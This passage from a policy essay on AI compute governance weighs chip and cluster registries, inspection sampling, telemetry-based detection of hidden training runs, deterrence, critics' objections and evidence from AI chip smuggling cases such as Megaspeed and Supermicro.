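Even with so low a limit, some developers may be able to avoid registration. In a simulation, Rahman found it feasible for a well-funded developer to stay below the proposed registration limits, at a cost that rises steeply with the size of the model. The simulation draws on published experiments and extrapolates to larger scales, so it is evidence only of what a developer could do. Rahman recommends countermeasures including whistleblowing, chip tracking and forensic accounting.

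This finding weakens the case for registering clusters more than the case for registering chips. A rule about clusters exempts everyone below the limit, whereas Belfield's scheme would record the sale of every state-of-the-art chip, whoever bought it. Officials could then ask why a buyer with no declared cluster keeps buying chips. They might still miss the pattern if the purchases went through several companies, which is presumably why Rahman's list includes forensic accounting.

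### What random inspections can find

Inspectors can't check millions of chips, so every proposal of this kind depends on sampling. Suppose a fraction f of the registered chips are missing from the places where the registry puts them. An inspector who picks one registered chip at random finds it in place with probability 1 − f. If the inspector makes n independent picks, the chance that every chip is in place is (1 − f)^n, so

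P(at least one gap) = 1 − (1 − f)^n

With 1% of the chips missing and 300 inspections, this comes to 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95%.

The size of the registry doesn't appear in the formula. As long as the sample is small compared with the whole, 300 inspections work as well for 10 million chips as for 100,000. But 1% of 10 million is 100,000 chips, enough for a cluster at the American threshold if they are as fast as H100s. An authority would do better to decide how many missing chips would worry it, and to work out the number of inspections from that. If the worrying number is 10,000, a 95% chance of finding at least one gap requires the following:

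| Registered chips | Share missing if 10,000 are gone | Inspections needed |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 10% | 29 |
| 1 million | 1% | 299 |
| 10 million | 0.1% | 2,995 |

These are small numbers for a government. Belfield reasons similarly that random audits would probably be enough to find evidence of diversion, because a frontier training run needs so many chips.

However, the inspections have to be random across chips, and chips are housed together in buildings. Suppose 100 data centres hold equal numbers of chips, and one has secretly sent all its chips elsewhere. Inspectors who check 100 chips at each of three sites make 300 inspections but have only a 3% chance of visiting the empty site. To get the 95% in the formula, they would have to spread the 300 checks over nearly all the buildings, which means a lot of travel. Moving chips into a few large data centres, as Scher and Thiergart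 suggest, would make the job easier.

A gap also doesn't prove a violation, because chips break and companies move them without updating the paperwork. If 2% of the entries are wrong for innocent reasons, inspectors who check 300 entries will find six gaps on average, and at least one 99.8% of the time. They then have to find out which gaps matter. If careless records kept producing innocent gaps, officials would soon learn to ignore them.

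Shavit's original treatment uses sampling to find undeclared training runs as well as to count chips. Each chip would keep snapshots of the weights it had worked on, so an inspector could find traces of an undeclared run even on a chip that was where it should be. In that case, f is the share of registered chips that hold such a trace. This would make inspections much more powerful, but chips would first have to save the snapshots in a form that their owner couldn't erase or fake.

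The formula does not account for chips that were never registered. If a company has 50,000 registered chips, all in place, and another 50,000 that were never registered, then f is zero, and inspectors have no chance of finding a gap whether they check 300 registered chips or all 50,000. Only the factory logs, sales reports and customs data could reveal the unregistered chips. A clean inspection result means that declared chips have stayed where they were declared, but people can easily mistake it for evidence that there are no others.

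### Records of what the chips are doing

An owner can also break the rules with chips that are registered and in place. To catch that, the authority needs to know how the owner uses them. Proposals range from very detailed records of use to very sparse ones.

The most detailed record is the training transcript, which contains everything needed to repeat a training run, including the data, the settings, the random numbers and copies of the weights saved along the way. An inspector can re-run a few short segments and see whether the results match. This takes far less computation than repeating the whole run, and it can confirm almost any fact about the run. Scher and Thiergart think that data centres could start keeping transcripts within a year, but that reliable checking is between one and five years off. Because a transcript holds nearly everything a rival would want to steal, both sides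 would have to trust the data centre that re-runs the segments.

Sparse records contain measurements such as a chip's power draw and its traffic with other chips. They reveal no code or data, so owners have less reason to object, but Scher and Thiergart expect that a determined state could fake many of them. As a compromise, they suggest that an inspector read the code once while measuring the chips running it, then monitor only the measurements and ask to see the code again if the pattern changes.

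Either kind of record can be used for compute accounting, in which the owner shows that the chips were too busy with permitted work to have done anything else. Ten thousand H100s could perform about 2.6 × 10^25 operations in a 30-day month at full theoretical speed. If the owner can show that the chips spent 80% of that time serving customers, at most 5 × 10^24 operations remain, which is half the EU's threshold for a single model. But after three such months the unexplained remainder reaches 1.5 × 10^25. The owner would then need to account for more of the time, or the authority would have to accept that it couldn't rule out a training run spread over several months. Even honest records won't match the chips' activity exactly. Chips often repeat calculations to save memory, so a run declared at 10^25 operations may have used 1.5 × 10^25, and a verifier can't easily distinguish the extra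 operations from hidden work.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* noted in April 2026 that earlier classifiers had recognised AI training with 95% accuracy, but that nobody had tested them systematically against deliberate disguise. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) have since tried to test how well sparse records work against someone who is trying to cheat.

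Researchers recorded nine readings that Nvidia chips already produce, including power, temperature, memory use and clock speed, once a second. They made 1,404 runs of 162 different tasks on nine types of chip, about 117 chip-hours in all. Some runs trained AI models, some used finished models to answer requests, and others did unrelated work such as rendering video or mining cryptocurrency. In 421 of the training runs, the researchers tried to disguise the training as something else. Over five rounds, they alternated between inventing new disguises and improving the program that had to detect training despite them.

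The program judged 98.2% of half-minute stretches correctly. It recognised 98.9% of the training and raised a false alarm on 3.06% of everything else. These figures include kinds of disguise it had already learned from. When Rahman and Tajdari held back one family of disguises at a time and tested the program on it, average accuracy fell to 92.2%. The program did worst on disguises designed with full knowledge of how an earlier version worked, scoring between 43% and 87%. Training spread over several chips was easier to spot, at 99.6% or better, which is encouraging because any run big enough to concern a regulator uses many chips.

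Even a 3% false-alarm rate would cause a lot of work. If a regulator monitored 10,000 machines that should all be answering customers' requests, and 20 of them were secretly training a model, then at the study's rates the program would flag about 20 machines that were training and 305 that weren't. Only about one flag in sixteen would be right. Watching for days instead of half a minute would remove the errors that come from chance, but not those caused by permitted work that always resembles training. Rahman and Tajdari note that a user can adjust the program to raise fewer alarms, but it would then miss more training.

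The largest tests used eight chips, while a frontier run uses thousands. The results also hold only if the readings are genuine. A cloud provider can trust readings from its own machines when the suspect is a customer, since the customer controls only the software. If the suspect owns the machines, the chips would need hardware that the owner couldn't tamper with, and the study leaves that to others. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites an estimate of 18 months to four years to develop secure mechanisms on the chip, and another four years before enough chips have them. Replication by another group would also help, because much of the evidence on whether governments could verify limits on training comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Rahman works and where Scher and Thiergart worked when they wrote their report.

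The program reports that a chip is training something, but not whether the run is above a threshold or whether anyone has declared it. Officials would need a registry to check whether it was declared. A registry and the program are therefore more useful together than separately, but neither would help with chips that the authority doesn't know about.

### From an incident back to its source

Tracing a violation requires less of a registry than detecting one, because the harm has already alerted investigators. If an AI system breaks into a bank's computers and investigators follow the attack to machines in a particular building, they can look up who owns the chips there. If the owner rents them out, its customer records should show who was using them at the time.

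Much of this would work without a registry. Investigators can usually identify the owner of a large commercial data centre, and a court can order the owner to name a customer. A registry would save time, which matters if the attack is still going on. It could help more when the machines are in an unmarked warehouse or belong to an unknown company. If police seize undeclared chips there, they can use the identifiers to trace the last recorded holder, probably more directly than through any other record, and that holder has to explain how the chips left their possession.

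But tracing the chips leads investigators to whoever ran the model, who may have had no part in making it. The attacker might have downloaded openly published weights or stolen them. To identify the developer, investigators would have to match the weights to a training run. Chip ownership records aren't enough for that, so they would need something like Shavit's snapshots or a full transcript.

### What it takes to deter a violation

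A registry could be useful without catching anyone if it persuaded would-be violators not to try. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, a post on the forum LessWrong, takes its condition for deterrence from work by Aumann and Lindell on adversaries who cheat only if they expect to get away with it. Such an adversary holds back if

p × L > G

where p is the chance of detection, L is the loss from being caught, and G is the expected gain from the violation. The post argues that this favours the defender, because the cheat has to stay hidden every time and the inspector needs to succeed only once. If each quarterly inspection has a 10% chance of finding a hidden cluster, the chance of finding it within two years is 1 − 0.9^8, or 57%. That assumes the inspections are independent. A hiding place that defeats the first inspection may well defeat the other seven.

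The registry adds to deterrence by raising p, the chance of detection. Suppose it raises p from 5% to 20%, and getting caught costs $100 million. The expected loss then rises from $5 million to $20 million. The registry therefore deters people who expect to gain between $5 million and $20 million, since those who expect less would already have held back and those who expect more will still go ahead. If getting caught costs only $1 million, the same registry deters only those who expect to gain between $50,000 and $200,000, which is less than any frontier training run is worth.

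New York's penalties are of this second kind. Even if the state were certain to catch a first violation and imposed the full $1 million, the smallest company that the RAISE Act counts as large, with revenue just over $500 million, would lose about 0.2% of its revenue. A company with revenue of $20 billion would lose 0.005%. The daily penalty for failing to register is smaller still. The EU's maximum penalty, 3% of turnover, is at least fifteen times as large a share of revenue as New York's $1 million.

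This needn't lead many companies to ignore New York's registry. The form requires so little that a company with nothing to hide gains almost nothing by not filing, and even a small fine outweighs that gain. But the penalties are too weak when a violation protects something valuable, such as a lead of several months over competitors. Any strong deterrent then has to come from outside the statute's fines, such as the risk of losing customers, being sued by victims, or losing access to a market.

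Belfield proposes that companies that refuse oversight be barred from accumulating large numbers of state-of-the-art chips, and that countries that refuse it be barred from importing them. Chips go out of date within a few years, sometimes within months, so a company can't protect itself by stockpiling them. If a company with $500 million in revenue lost a fifth of it by missing a generation of chips, it would lose $100 million, a hundred times New York's first penalty. The chip registry would help officials enforce the sanction as well as detect the violation, since they would need to know whether the company was getting chips through someone else.

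To be deterred, a would-be violator must also believe that the government would impose the sanction. Cutting off a leading developer would hurt its customers and might help a foreign rival, so ministers would hesitate, and the developer knows that. If it thinks it would have a one in ten chance of being sanctioned if caught, a $100 million loss becomes an expected loss of $10 million. With a 20% chance of detection, the expected loss falls to $2 million, and a registry that made detection certain would raise it only to $10 million.

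## The case against compulsory registration without proof

Compulsory registration imposes burdens from its first day. Companies spend time on filings, officials spend time reading them, and government computers store sensitive information about the industry. The benefits supporters promise, such as deterrence and traceability, come later, if at all. Critics conclude that a state should show what a registry does before compelling anyone to file.

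*AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, 2024) gives a detailed account of the difficulties. Guha and colleagues ask whether anyone could comply with an AI rule, and whether compliance would be reasonably likely to reduce the harm at a feasible cost. They urge caution but don't rule registration out. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, one of the essay's eleven authors, had also helped write the 2023 proposal for a national registry, so the two sides may be closer than their conclusions suggest.

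Guha and colleagues open with the alarm over synthetic biology in 2010, when Congress held a hearing and commentators feared that amateurs would build deadly viruses at home. The disasters didn't happen, and a later study found that most of the hobbyists were still learning the basics. This doesn't show that fears about AI are also false, but it is a reason to ask where officials' time would prevent the most harm. To stop someone from making a virus with a chatbot's help, Guha and colleagues suggest that governments might do better to investigate the laboratories that make DNA to order. They also found that Wikipedia offered much the same pointers as chatbots had given in a 2023 experiment. That comparison is weak evidence about the far more capable models of 2026, but governments would still have to decide whether registration is the best use of officials' time.

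### Thresholds and danger

Officials can't enforce a registry unless they can tell which models belong on it. A law could select models by what they can do, but Guha and colleagues object that researchers have no agreed way to measure something like catastrophic risk, and that a model's abilities change after release. Officials might test a model in March and leave it off the registry, then find in June that it passes the threshold when connected to software tools.

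Counting the operations used in training avoids that problem, but better algorithms keep widening the gap between the models the law lists and the ones people fear. The gap may grow faster than the nine-month doubling mentioned earlier suggests. Ball (2025), a policy researcher at the Mercatus Center, puts the improvement at about 400% a year in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*. If that means a fourfold gain, a threshold will be wrong by a factor of 16 after two years, compared with about 6 at the slower rate. Ball adds that a fixed threshold also eventually covers too many models, because the largest models keep growing and smaller firms cross a line that only the leading firms once reached.

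A model can also gain abilities from compute that the threshold doesn't count. In distillation, a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a large one, and the small model takes on much of the large one's ability. Fine-tuning typically needs less than 1% of the compute used in pre-training, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*. In inference scaling, users use more compute when they run the model, by letting it reason for longer or generating many answers and keeping the best.

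*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) suggests that an ability that takes 10^26 training operations in a model that answers in one pass might take only 10^24 in a model that makes repeated attempts. These figures are illustrative rather than measured. But Ansari also compared the EU AI Act, the rescinded American order and the UK's non-statutory approach, and found that none attaches any duty to the compute used to run a model.

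Models released in 2025 give the objection some empirical support. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* says that GPT-5 would have needed about 10^27 operations of pre-training if OpenAI had kept to its earlier pattern. Instead, it used less than its predecessor, GPT-4.5. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't* explains that OpenAI had concentrated on post-training, the work done on a model after pre-training. *How to update if pre-training is dead*, a LessWrong post, estimates that DeepSeek-R1-0528 and Kimi K2, two Chinese models with open weights, each took about 3 × 10^24 operations to pre-train. That is less than a third of the EU's threshold and about a thirtieth of New York's, though the estimate is informal and leaves out later training.

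Supporters of thresholds concede much of this. The Institute for Law & AI, commenting in 2025 on a draft of California's report on frontier AI, accepted that any threshold will become obsolete but held that the law still needs one. It proposed letting officials change the number. The European Commission already has that power, and *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, most of whose authors work at the same institute, describes ways for American agencies to revise a rule first and take comments afterwards. The paper also cites a survey that found agencies were more likely to review their rules when the law set a fixed interval.

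The article's other remedy is a safety buffer. It reports that improvements made after training can be worth 5 to 30 times the original training compute. Officials worried about the abilities of a 10^26 model would therefore need to set the threshold between about 3 × 10^24 and 2 × 10^25. The lower figure would just about cover the two Chinese models but also require filings from many developers whose models raise no concern.

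*A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) recommends that any measure of a model's performance include the compute used to run it. A registration law could hardly do this, because a developer filing before release doesn't know how much compute users will use. Officials would need continuing reports on use, and Ansari warns that monitoring individual queries affects users' privacy in a way that monitoring training runs doesn't.

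No revision will make a compute threshold a reliable test of danger, so the objection defeats any registry that a government presents as a list of the dangerous models. The objection is weaker against a list of large developers. By the forum post's estimate, GPT-4.5 took between 3 × 10^26 and 6 × 10^26 operations, which would put OpenAI above New York's compute threshold however it trained GPT-5. Epoch AI also expected OpenAI's next flagship to use more compute than GPT-4.5. Ball himself thinks it is better to regulate companies than models, partly because rules for companies can cover everything they build, including systems they never release.

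Part of the objection also doesn't apply to a registry of clusters, since a developer who uses less compute in training and more in inference still needs chips. But such a registry can't track models that run on ordinary machines. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reports that abilities that first appear in frontier models are likely to be widely available in less than a year, through open models that a personal computer can run.

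### What officials can check

A registration form is short, but Guha and colleagues point out that checking whether the answers are true is expensive. A developer may make claims that only an audit can test, and the authority may lack both the power to inspect and staff who know how. They cite clinical trials in the United States, where sponsors often ignored a reporting requirement that officials seldom enforced.

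A registry could also receive more filings than its staff can check. In 2023 the model-sharing site Hugging Face held more than 120,000 models. Suppose 1% of them had to be registered, and each filing took one working day to read and twenty to check properly. Five or six officials could read all 1,200 filings in a year, but checking them all would take more than a hundred officials. An authority with a staff of ten would miss errors in individual filings and overlook the few filings that describe something alarming.

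A high threshold solves most of this problem. If only thirty models qualified, three people could check them all in a year. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* reports that only two models had passed 10^23 operations in 2017, but over 200 had by the time it was written, so the workload depends heavily on the threshold. But a high threshold also lets through more of the small, capable models that make thresholds unreliable, so a government has to choose between checking more models and missing more of these.

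A small registry still needs skilled staff. Guha and colleagues describe a serious shortage of AI expertise in American government. They also note that at least eight federal agencies already have some authority over AI, so a legislature must decide who keeps the registry and how the others get to use it. Ball doubts that Congress would fund the work even if it supported the policy. His example is the Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces the export controls on AI chips and would have run the reporting scheme that the Commerce Department proposed in 2024. Both parties have often supported those controls, yet in 2025 the bureau had outdated computer systems, too little money for the job and the prospect of a budget cut. New York avoids part of the funding problem by charging large developers for the office that supervises them, but the office still has to find people who can judge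 a compute estimate.

Supporters of registration have no good answer to critics if the state won't pay for checks. Even *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* says that a threshold will be ineffective if regulators can't know whether a developer has reached it. Officials can use an unchecked registry to see whom to contact, but even a carefully drafted law won't help them find developers who lie on the form or never submit it.

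### How developers adapt

Developers have a reason to avoid meeting any criterion that would require them to register. Guha and colleagues cite Nvidia, which responded to the American export controls by designing slower chips that fell just below the limit. Officials then had to decide whether the company had done what they wanted or had defeated the purpose of the rule.

Avoidance does more harm to a registry than to a ban. A developer who stops a run at 9 × 10^25 operations to avoid a threshold of 10^26 gives up a tenth of the compute, and the government gets no record of the model. Developers could also train several models below the threshold and combine their outputs, or rent machines in a country with no registry. If the law used test scores instead of compute, they could adjust a model so that it scored low on the test but kept the ability.

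How hard a developer tries to avoid a duty probably depends on how burdensome the duty is. Few companies would redesign an expensive training run to avoid a form that takes an afternoon, so keeping registration minimal and confidential is a good defence against avoidance. This defence stops working when a legislature attaches audits, safety plans or liability to the same threshold, because a developer who avoids registration then avoids those duties too. It also doesn't work against a developer who wants secrecy for its own sake.

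### Who bears the cost

Guha and colleagues object that registration could leave the government knowing less about AI. Much of what outsiders understand about large models comes from researchers who work on open ones. If a doctoral student has to file before modifying such a model, or may not run one that its developer never registered, researchers will run fewer independent tests. Developers might also decide that publishing weights isn't worth the trouble. Fewer people could then tell officials whether the information in the growing number of filings was accurate.

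A legislature can largely prevent this by placing the duty on the original developer and exempting researchers. There is still disagreement about how to treat open models. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* suggests that they may deserve a lower threshold for some requirements, because other people can train them further and nobody can recall them after release. Guha and colleagues think that the same openness helps people find faults, and they cite an open cybersecurity project that has identified more than 30,000 issues in shared software. Which view is right depends on whether the good done by outsiders who find a model's flaws outweighs the harm done by those who exploit them, and the answer may change as models become more capable.

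Small companies also object that compliance would take a larger share of their revenue. If it cost $1 million a year, including lawyers and staff, that would be 0.2% of revenue for a company that earns $500 million and 20% for one that earns $5 million. Registration alone would cost far less. Guha and colleagues worry mainly about laws that combine it with heavier duties, which could leave development to a few large organisations, and they suspect that some companies support regulation for this reason. Ball opposes a central regulator but disagrees about the motive, saying that technology companies have rarely lobbied for rules to keep out competitors. He expects more trouble from professions that AI threatens, such as lawyers and doctors, which could press a regulator to slow AI down.

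A revenue floor spares small firms almost entirely. California's SB 53, a transparency law, reserves its main duties for developers with very large amounts of compute and more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to *SB 53 APCP Analysis September 2025* (2025), a committee analysis from the state's legislature. New York uses the same figure. But *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which shares six authors with the Stanford essay, says that thresholds based on features of the developer, such as headcount, may miss key players, and that training compute may be the most attractive option, according to *California Frontier AI Working Group Issues Final Report on Frontier Model Regulation* (2025), a post on the legal blog Inside Global Tech. A revenue floor has the same fault, because it leaves out well-funded start-ups with few sales.

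A minimum spending threshold would fit better. California's earlier bill, SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, covered a model only if its training compute had cost more than $100 million. Such a rule would exempt nearly every university and small firm but still cover those start-ups.

Companies also fear for their trade secrets. These could be stolen, and Ball adds that an official might use a filing against the company that submitted it, as might another agency that obtained it. A company that expects this will tell the government as little as it can. Ball thinks companies would trust a neutral private body more, and points to the Frontier Model Forum, through which leading developers have begun to share safety information.

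The natural reply is again to keep filings confidential and ask few questions. A thief would gain little from New York's form, which covers names, addresses and owners. But a registry with so little sensitive information may also be of little use to officials. Hadfield's case for registration depends on officials learning about compute, data and architecture, which are the facts that companies most want to protect. A government could reduce this conflict by collecting detailed figures only when it has a use for them, but it can't remove it entirely.

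### False assurance

Suppose a minister asks whether the government knows about the country's most powerful AI systems, and an official answers that every company above the threshold has filed. The answer sounds complete, but it is accurate only for the companies the office could identify, and it leaves out models below the threshold. If the minister then drops a plan to protect whistleblowers or to study open models, the registry has made the country less safe.

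Guha and colleagues warn that regulation that ignores feasibility risks becoming "window dressing". They are writing about AI rules in general and don't present this as a finding about registries, so the danger is plausible for registries but hasn't been measured.

In the earlier invented example, a registry raised the chance of finding a hidden run from 0.06 to 0.21. Suppose the government, reassured by the registry, spends less on the second source, and the chance of a trace falls from 0.3 to 0.1. Investigators then have a 0.07 chance of finding the run, barely better than the 0.06 they would have had without the registry. If the chance of a trace falls below about 0.09, their chance of finding the run is lower than it would have been with no registry.

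Any registry carries this risk, because the risk depends on how officials use the list. A law could reduce it by protecting the budget for other sources of information and by requiring the authority to publish, next to the number of registered models, its best estimate of how many comparable models are unregistered.

### Monitoring inside the chip

Ball has a separate objection to proposals for chips that monitor the work they do. He argues that such a mechanism would at least put a government-mandated security weakness in every advanced AI chip, and at worst give the government a back door for observing all the computing done on those chips. He compares it to the wiretapping system that American telephone companies had to build for the police, which helped Chinese hackers get into the country's networks.

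He also expects it to drive some AI work underground. People can already run sophisticated models on their own computers, and groups have trained modest ones on machines scattered across many locations. Anyone who disliked being watched could move to hardware without the mechanism. Ball says that smugglers and middlemen found ways round the export controls on AI chips, and that within about two years the American government had gone from restricting a narrow range of products to trying to regulate large clusters and advanced models worldwide. A chip registry could grow in the same way if developers kept evading it with smaller clusters, since officials would have a reason to lower the threshold until it covered thousands of harmless owners.

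The security argument applies to some of the methods that would make a registry much better at detection, such as chips that save snapshots of the models they train. It doesn't apply to a plain record of who owns which chips. A serial number and a bill of sale give a hacker no way into the machine, though a stolen list of locations could help a thief or a saboteur. A government can accept Ball's objection and still keep ownership records, but it would then have to give up the methods the objection covers or show that they can be secure.

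Ball proposes a voluntary form of AI governance, in which private bodies authorised by the government would certify developers who choose to join. Those developers would get some protection from lawsuits in return. The scheme might improve the conduct of well-known companies, but it would do little to find a developer that stayed out, so it is no substitute for registration if the worry is concealment.

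### What the critics would use a registry for

Guha and colleagues think that registration on its own is best suited to filling gaps in what regulators know, and that its benefit is clearest when it informs a government decision. Before creating a registry, they would have officials identify the useful regulation that is being delayed by a lack of information. If an office can't name anything it would do differently after reading the filings, it has no good reason to ask for them.

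Their first recommendation is adverse event reporting, in which developers and others tell the government about harmful incidents. They favour it because it can adapt to new risks and needs little technical capacity. But it works better with a registry. Suppose three hospitals report dangerous advice from an AI system, and each knows the system by a different product name. An official needs to learn that all three products use the same model, who made it, and whether the current version still has the fault. A registry can supply a common name for the model and the developer's address, and the government doesn't have to find developers who are hiding for it to be useful in this way.

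They add that developers could register their safety tests in advance, including the data and measures they planned to use, which would make it harder to run twenty tests and publish only the best three. The essay also infers from a study of hedge funds that a duty to register may lead companies to keep better records and put someone in charge of compliance.

The EU's notification duty is easier to defend by the Stanford standard than a list that nobody uses, because the Commission learns from it which models must meet the rules on systemic risk. New York's registration form contributes less by itself. The office can use it to see which companies must file incident reports and risk summaries, and whom to contact when one doesn't arrive.

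## What AI registries and chip tracking have revealed so far

Critics of registration ask whether any AI registry has led officials to something they would otherwise have missed. Existing schemes have produced little evidence either way. There is much more evidence from chip smuggling, because prosecutors and journalists have spent years investigating people who were trying to avoid detection.

### The record of the registration schemes

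To answer the critics, an authority would have to find an unregistered developer or model and show that the registry helped it do so. A count of filings wouldn't be enough, because it shows only who complied.

The American scheme had little chance to produce such a case. It lasted less than fifteen months, and McKernon and colleagues pointed out in a 2024 review of American, European and Chinese rules that no existing model had used enough compute to reach its threshold. At first, companies could therefore report only planned runs and runs in progress. GPT-4.5, which probably exceeded the threshold, came out five weeks after President Trump rescinded the order. The Commerce Department may have learned something new about the known companies it surveyed, such as a weakness in their security. But it planned to keep later reports confidential, so outsiders might never have heard of a useful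 discovery.

The EU's notification duty has now lasted slightly longer than the American one did, although the Commission couldn't fine anyone under it until August 2026. It would be useful to know how many models the Commission has designated without first receiving a notification, since each would be a model that officials found and its provider had not reported. But officials may have learned of such a model from the news, in which case the registry would not have helped them find it.

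China's registry is the oldest of these and, according to McKernon and colleagues, the most comprehensive. It covers recommendation algorithms, software that generates synthetic media, and chatbots. They think its main purpose is to align algorithms with the political and social aims of the Chinese Communist Party. This requires officials to know about widely used services, which are easy to find without a registry. Even many fines for unfiled chatbots wouldn't show that the scheme could find a laboratory that kept a model private.

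The 2024 review describes the legal terms of all these schemes but mentions no undeclared model discovered through any of them. This is weak evidence against registration, because the review was published before the European duty began to apply.

New York's portal opened too recently to have produced results. The state has also created a centre at Binghamton University, backed by $55 million, to evaluate advanced AI systems independently, The Paypers reports. The centre will help the supervising office review the safety frameworks that companies submit. It could detect false claims by registered companies, which the registration form can't do, but it will begin with companies the office already knows.

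### How many chips reached China

The United States has restricted exports of the most advanced AI chips to China since 2022. Smugglers moved over 450,000 of them into the country in 2024 and 2025 alone, according to an estimate that Tavenner (2026) cites but does not adopt as a firm count. The article, *Should We Track AI Chips?*, is an interview with Jacob Feldgoise of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET).

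The figure probably comes from Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), which gives a median of 466,000 chips. An analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk arrived at 452,000, which is closer, but that figure is in H100-equivalents, the number of H100 chips that would have the same total computing capacity. CNAS (2025), the Center for a New American Security, had earlier estimated about 140,000 chips for 2024. Epoch AI compares the three estimates, giving a 90% range for each:

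| Estimate | Period | Chips | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 136,000 (17,000–772,000) | 103,000 (13,000–599,000) |
| ChinaTalk | 2024–25 | 378,000 (191,000–1,012,000) | 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million) |
| Epoch AI | 2024–25 | 466,000 (211,000–1,086,000) | 663,000 (294,000–1,593,000) |

Epoch AI estimated the quantity of smuggled chips in two ways and combined the results. The first estimate started from indictments and news reports, which allege that about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents, were diverted from the legitimate supply chain in 2024 and 2025. Epoch AI lowered this figure to account for false allegations and chips that never arrived, then raised it to account for undetected smuggling.

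Most of the uncertainty comes from scaling up from known cases to a total. Epoch AI assumed that investigators and journalists had detected between 10% and 80% of diverted compute, with a median of about 25%, though a note in the same report gives the upper limit as 60%. For every 100,000 chips in known cases, a detection rate of 10% implies a total of a million, and a rate of 80% implies 125,000. Nobody has measured the rate for chips. Epoch AI drew on detection rates for tax evasion, which it puts at 25%, and corporate fraud, which it puts at 33%.

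The other calculation began with chips on sale in China, where US export controls have no force and dealers can trade openly. Epoch AI multiplied the number of dealers, between 38 and 150 in 2024, by the number of chips each might sell in a year, between 204 and 12,000. It then added an allowance for buyers who arrange their own smuggling. The two calculations gave reasonably close medians of 530,000 and 700,000 H100-equivalents.

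These estimates do not show what share of smuggling existing methods detect. Known cases involve 157,000 chips, about a third of the estimated 466,000, but Epoch AI partly derived that total from an assumed detection rate, so the fraction mostly reflects the assumption. The dealer-based calculation avoids this circularity but is too imprecise to help. Its 90% range runs from 230,000 to 2.3 million, so the known cases could be anywhere from about an eighth of the total to all of it.

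The agreement between research groups is also weaker evidence than it appears, because ChinaTalk and Epoch AI both built on the CNAS model. The reporting behind that model is broader, however. CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) says that six news outlets independently found evidence of large-scale smuggling. It adds that only two of 22 notable models developed exclusively in China were trained on Chinese chips, although some of the others could have used chips Nvidia sold legally.

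### How the known cases came to light

Two cases account for more than four-fifths of the chips in Epoch AI's list. One was discovered through almost the same comparison that a chip registry would use.

Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips by November 2025. Nvidia had catalogued the equipment in the company's data centres and found the equivalent of about 86,000. Bloomberg reported the mismatch, which leaves about 50,000 chips unaccounted for. There may be a lawful explanation for some or all of them, and Epoch AI's model allows that Megaspeed may have diverted none. But GZERO Media's *How China gets the AI chips it's not supposed to have* (2026) reports an allegation that some of the servers ended up at a technology company in Shanghai, and says that Nvidia has put Megaspeed on an internal list of customers it won't sell to.

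The Megaspeed case is the best evidence so far that a chip registry could detect something. Megaspeed began importing in 2023 or later, so the gap had at most three years to grow. If a regulator had received the import figures and the site figures every quarter, it could have asked about the first few thousand missing chips. The regulator would have needed Megaspeed to declare its sites and someone other than Megaspeed to count the chips there. Journalists eventually found the gap without a registry, but with one, a regulator could have found it earlier and made the same check on companies that no reporter was investigating.

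The other large case is less encouraging. US prosecutors accuse employees of Supermicro, an American server maker, of diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers through a front company. Epoch AI converts that to about 80,000 chips. In the indictment, prosecutors explicitly allege that $510 million worth reached China in April and May 2025. The Bureau of Industry and Security had put a hold on shipments to the front company long before the indictment became public, so the authorities already knew the buyer's name and had doubts about it.

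According to GZERO Media, the smugglers showed American inspectors dummy servers and used a hairdryer to remove labels and serial numbers. Even an inspector with a complete list of serial numbers might have been deceived by dummies with the right labels. Electricity records would have been harder to fake, since thousands of working AI chips use far more power than a warehouse of dummies. The indictment also alleges that the front company couldn't have stored or used all the servers it bought. A registry that required buyers to say where their chips were running might have exposed that problem if officials had checked the declared building's power supply.

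Inspections by sellers have a poor record too. Nvidia requires buyers of its most powerful servers to accept visits, but GZERO Media reports that local salespeople at Nvidia and Supermicro, who have an interest in making further sales, often carry them out. Prosecutors have accused some inspectors of conspiring with smugglers. In an earlier case, a broker who called himself William ordered 2,400 chips, enough to trigger a visit from Nvidia. Its staff wanted to check that the equipment was properly installed, which would not establish whether the buyer was allowed to have it.

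Investigators have also found signs of smuggling by comparing records kept for other purposes. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. The $3.2 billion gap is consistent with large-scale smuggling, but it doesn't identify any smuggler, and trade statistics often disagree for innocent reasons, such as goods passing through a third country. With a registry of chips by serial number, investigators could identify which companies to question about such a gap.

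C4ADS, an American non-profit organisation, followed individual transactions in procurement and shipping records. According to Tom's Hardware's *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold*, C4ADS traced 56 chips worth $1.7 million to Chinese institutions over about half a year, and $13.4 million of chips that travelled through south-east Asia between 2022 and 2025. These records name the companies involved, but the amounts are tiny next to $2.5 billion. C4ADS counted only chips explicitly named in the records, so a smuggler could avoid being counted by labelling the chips "computer equipment".

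In October 2026 a security firm called Lava found 4,724 Nvidia chips whose monitoring software was open to anyone on the internet and whose internet addresses appeared to be in China. They included 32 B300s, a recent model subject to strict export licensing. The Vanguard USA's *Exposed GPU monitors reveal Nvidia B300s on China IPs* (2026) reports the firm's warning that internet addresses can mislead about location and that the finding doesn't prove a violation. Lava could trace the chips only to those addresses, but the software also gave each chip's unique identifier, which officials with a registry could have used to look up who last held it.

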